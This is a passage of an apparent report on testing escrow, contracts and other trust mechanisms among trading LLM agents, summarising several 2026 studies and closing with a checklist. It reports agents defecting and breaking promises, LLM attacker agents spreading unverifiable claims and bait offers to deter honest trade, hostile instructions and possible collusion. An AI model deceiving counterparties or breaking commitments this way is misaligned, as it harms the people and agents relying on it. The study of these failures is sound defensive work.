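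For each run, the tester should record the most each agent lost, whether good work went unpaid, whether the deal was completed and how long it took. A small maximum loss means little by itself, since an arrangement that blocks every deal never loses the price. The tester should also separate the results for buyers from those for sellers, and separate them by kind of pressure, because not every kind makes results worse. In *BazaarBench* (2026), which simulates markets where LLM agents trade with one another, hostile instructions cut the share of agreed deals that ended without a failure from 30.7% to 21.7%, while deadline pressure raised it to 34.7%.

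It takes many runs to show that an arrangement rarely fails. One that fails 5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 60 runs without a failure. A hostile test can only disprove a loss bound, because a cleverer attacker may find a way past it that the tester missed.

It helps to keep the agents' work fixed and change one thing at a time. Sun and colleagues did this by sending the same 64 document hashes through the escrow, altering the evidence in one test, replacing the result in another and using an evaluator that did not respond in a third. Letting the seller start an automated check stopped every bad payment and got all the good work paid for, as it had in their evaluator tests.

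The researchers also simulated a list-sorting job with 364 different lists. For a given arrangement and type of failure, the outcome was the same for every list. If a program can check the work, B therefore probably learns more by testing another type of failure than by repeating a test with another report.

### How agents behave in simple games

Tests can also show whether agents cooperate when theory says they could. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by defecting but everybody does better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points. With no mechanism to support cooperation, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned the least.

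The researchers then added four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see what a new partner did recently. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them under published rules. For example, it may cooperate if everybody uses it and defect otherwise.
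- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed rules and the players voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, from 0% if everybody defects to 100% if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games | Trust game, two players | Public goods game, three players |
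|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% | 3% |
| Repetition | 59% | 89% | 33% |
| Reputation | 32% | 67% | 17% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | 43% | 10% |
| Mediation | 70% | 81% | 47% |
| Contracts | 80% | 78% | 88% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation as a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In practice, the agents achieved between 23% and 80% of the possible gain. So even if honest behaviour is provably an equilibrium, B can't assume that agents will reach it, especially since defecting throughout is also an equilibrium.

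Repetition worked best in the trust game, which is the closest to a deal in which B pays in advance. If B and S expect to trade often, they may not need a contract. Repetition did much worse in the public goods game, where a player has to deal with two others at once.

Reputation did poorly partly because the models used it badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

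The averages also combine very different results for individual models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. B should therefore check its own result as well as the total.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens if users gradually move to the models that earn more. Cooperation rose to 99% or more under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 2% without a mechanism. This is encouraging, though it assumes users can tell which models earn more. The researchers ran each combination only three times, and all six models are now older.

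### A market with more and more cheats

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested a market in which agents could choose their partners. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. In any trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing.

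The market ran for 200 rounds. The researchers added four cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The cheats always defected. The table shows the average gain of an honest agent.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out the trade for both sides | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
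| Agents can cut links to cheats and find new partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty of 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| A court that charges 1 for each complaint | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

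If both sides used the mediator, neither could defect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study of rule enforcement among AI agents, summarizes the result as showing that preventing defection works better than punishing it. This is only part of the explanation, because the regulator punished cheats and still did better than communication alone. The two worst mechanisms required an agent to pay to punish another, and most agents would rather leave that cost to others.

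#### Why penalty contracts did badly

Under contracts, the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717. Ng and Shen attribute the drop to the extra steps and agents' fear of the penalty, and note that honest agents gained little from contracts they would have kept anyway. Agents proposed 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, 708 ended in a breach.

The fixed penalty may also have been too small for larger trades. An agent that breaks a contract keeps the goods it owed. If it kept three units and traded them elsewhere for goods worth 9, it would be 3 ahead after paying the penalty. No penalty could deter the added cheats, which defected regardless of their losses.

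In the last 50 rounds, honest agents earned slightly more with contracts than with communication alone. Most of the overall shortfall from contracts came earlier, when there were few cheats or none. This suggests that contracts cost too much for a mostly honest market but become worthwhile as cheating spreads.

In the games that Tewolde and colleagues tested, contracts did best overall. Without a mechanism, agents almost always defected, so there was a lot of room for contracts to improve the results. The players voted once on the terms and could set payments large enough to remove any gain from defecting. In the market, agents remembered which neighbours had cheated, so they could already trade fairly well without contracts. A contract added several steps to each trade, and an agent could always avoid it by trading directly.

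#### How far to trust the result for mediation

Mediation in this market was free and always correct. Agents used it for 57.8% of their 8,330 trades, or about 4,800. If honest agents made nearly all of these trades, a fee of about 0.65 per side on each one would have erased mediation's lead over communication alone. A real escrow with a fee and an unreliable evaluator could do worse than the results in the table.

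Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with LLM agents and improved the agents' instructions over six versions. The strongest attack cut honest agents' gain by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. The attackers sent 1,099 private messages that mentioned a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. They also made 766 bait offers. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator still protected the trades that took place, but it could not stop the attackers from talking honest agents out of trading.

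Each condition and each attack had only one run. The first and crudest attack appeared to raise honest agents' gain by 14%, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance. The researchers also didn't try the strongest attack on the other mechanisms.

### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents write their own terms. In the paper's game, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of coloured squares and spend a chip of the matching colour on each move. One player starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. A player can promise to spend chips on the other's later moves and then break the promise. Six models broke 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

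The most successful contracts listed the squares each player would pay for, and software made the payments automatically. They raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards that neither player could finish alone, the form of the contract mattered a great deal:

| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Code that pays automatically | 79% |
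| Ordinary language that an AI judge interprets | 46% |

Contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code. Both kinds left gaps, because each player needed two chips from the other and the contracts supplied only about 1.3. But players with contracts in ordinary language agreed to half as many further deals, often because they thought the contract was enough. So a partial contract can be worse than none if the agents treat it as complete. B can test for this by leaving something out of the agreement, such as who supplies the list of buildings, and seeing whether the agents notice.

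On boards where only one player needed help, contracts written in code raised that player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the other's. So an agent that can manage without its counterparty may have little reason to sign. The models mostly played each board once, and only against copies of themselves, so the results don't show how a strong model would treat a weak one.

### When many agents depend on the same money

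An arrangement may protect each deal but fail when many agents need the same money at once. If customers think an insurance reserve is running out, for example, each has a reason to claim before the others. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in three situations of this kind:

- Fifteen depositors decide whether to leave their money in a bank, which has to sell assets at a discount if too many withdraw.
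- Eight creditors decide whether to renew loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later.
- Fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project that needs fourteen.

Each situation could end well if enough agents took part. The study compared commitments that the bank, borrower or founder paid for, commitments that it requested without paying, and coalitions that the participants formed themselves. The simulation enforced every commitment while it lasted. Agents could choose what to disclose about their commitments, but whatever they disclosed had to be true.

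| Mechanism | Bank survived | Borrower repaid everybody | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid commitments | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid commitments | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Paid commitments launched the most projects, but unpaid commitments and coalitions produced a higher total payoff in all three situations. A bank that promises to pay depositors for staying also owes more, which makes it weaker.

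The timing of commitments seems to matter more than the amount of money. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Some of this difference may arise because some models tend both to commit early and to withdraw less. But the result suggests that agents sharing a reserve should agree before a shortage on how to handle it, and be able to verify how many others have agreed.

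B can't predict from the averages how its own model will behave. With coalitions, five of the seven models saved the bank in all five runs, but the one labelled GPT-terra lost it every time. Every agent in a run used the same model, so a mixed group might behave differently.

### Whether each protection still works at the next step

An arrangement can fail even when each of its parts works by itself. Suppose the evaluator correctly rejects a worthless report, but the payment program checks only whether B signed the order. S then receives 100 despite the rejection.

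The arrangement here lacks what Sun and colleagues call *guarantee closure*. An arrangement has guarantee closure if every protection the deal needs exists and still governs the later decisions that depend on it. A *break* occurs when a later step ignores a protection, as the payment program does here. A *hole* is a missing protection or a missing way to recover, such as when S has no way around a silent evaluator. A property is *unestablished* if nobody has shown whether it holds.

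Researchers tested eight versions of a simple job. A program could check the work in some versions, while others needed an evaluator's judgement. Payment took place on the same blockchain as the check or on a different one, and in some versions it didn't wait for a verdict. The researchers ran each version under 15 conditions, including silence, false approval, late delivery and swapped results, and repeated each condition with seven combinations of repairs, for a total of 840 runs. Together, the eight versions needed 68 properties.

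| Result | Before repairs | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 9 | 16 |
| Unestablished | 38 | 40 |
| Missing (holes) | 18 | 12 |
| Ignored by a later step (breaks) | 3 | 0 |

The repairs made payment depend on a valid approval of the same work, let S start an automatic check, and kept a record of each decision. They removed every break, but 12 holes remained. Eight concerned payment on time, and the other four concerned work that needs judgement, which only the evaluator could accept. In 7 of 11 cases involving such work, sellers that had done a good job were still not paid by the deadline.

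The researchers designed these versions and chose the failures, so 16 out of 68 doesn't measure the systems that agents use today. The 40 unestablished properties are not known failures. They include whether a seller is as capable as it claims and whether agents could profit by colluding, and a single test run can't settle either question.

### A checklist for judging an arrangement

For each protection, B should ask which later decision relies on it, then run a test in which that decision could go wrong.

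| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does payment depend on the evaluator's verdict? | S receives the money after a rejection |
| Does the verdict apply to this job and this file? | An approval for another report releases the payment |
| Can S get paid if the evaluator is silent? | Good work ends in a refund |
| Can the agents replace a faulty approval in time? | The job expires although the evaluator approved good work |
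| Does the acceptance condition stop poor work? | S earns more from a worthless report than from a good one |
| Do the deadlines allow for the slowest step? | Deals succeed in quick tests and fail when messages are slow |
| Is the loss bound correct? | An agent loses more than the bound in any run |
| Is the deposit large enough? | A cheat ends up with more than an honest agent |
| Is the protection worth its cost to both sides? | Agents avoid it, or complete fewer deals although nobody cheats |
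| Does the agreement cover everything the deal needs? | Both agents follow it and the deal still fails |
| Can an outsider check what happened? | The records don't show why the escrow paid or refused |
| Can the arrangement survive many failures at once? | One faulty model or supplier stops many deals |

When B calculates its exposure, it should assume that any protection it hasn't tested will fail. If nobody has checked that a rejection stops the escrow from releasing the payment, for example, B should count the full 100 as exposed. It should also repeat the tests after any change to the models, the evaluator or the payment software.
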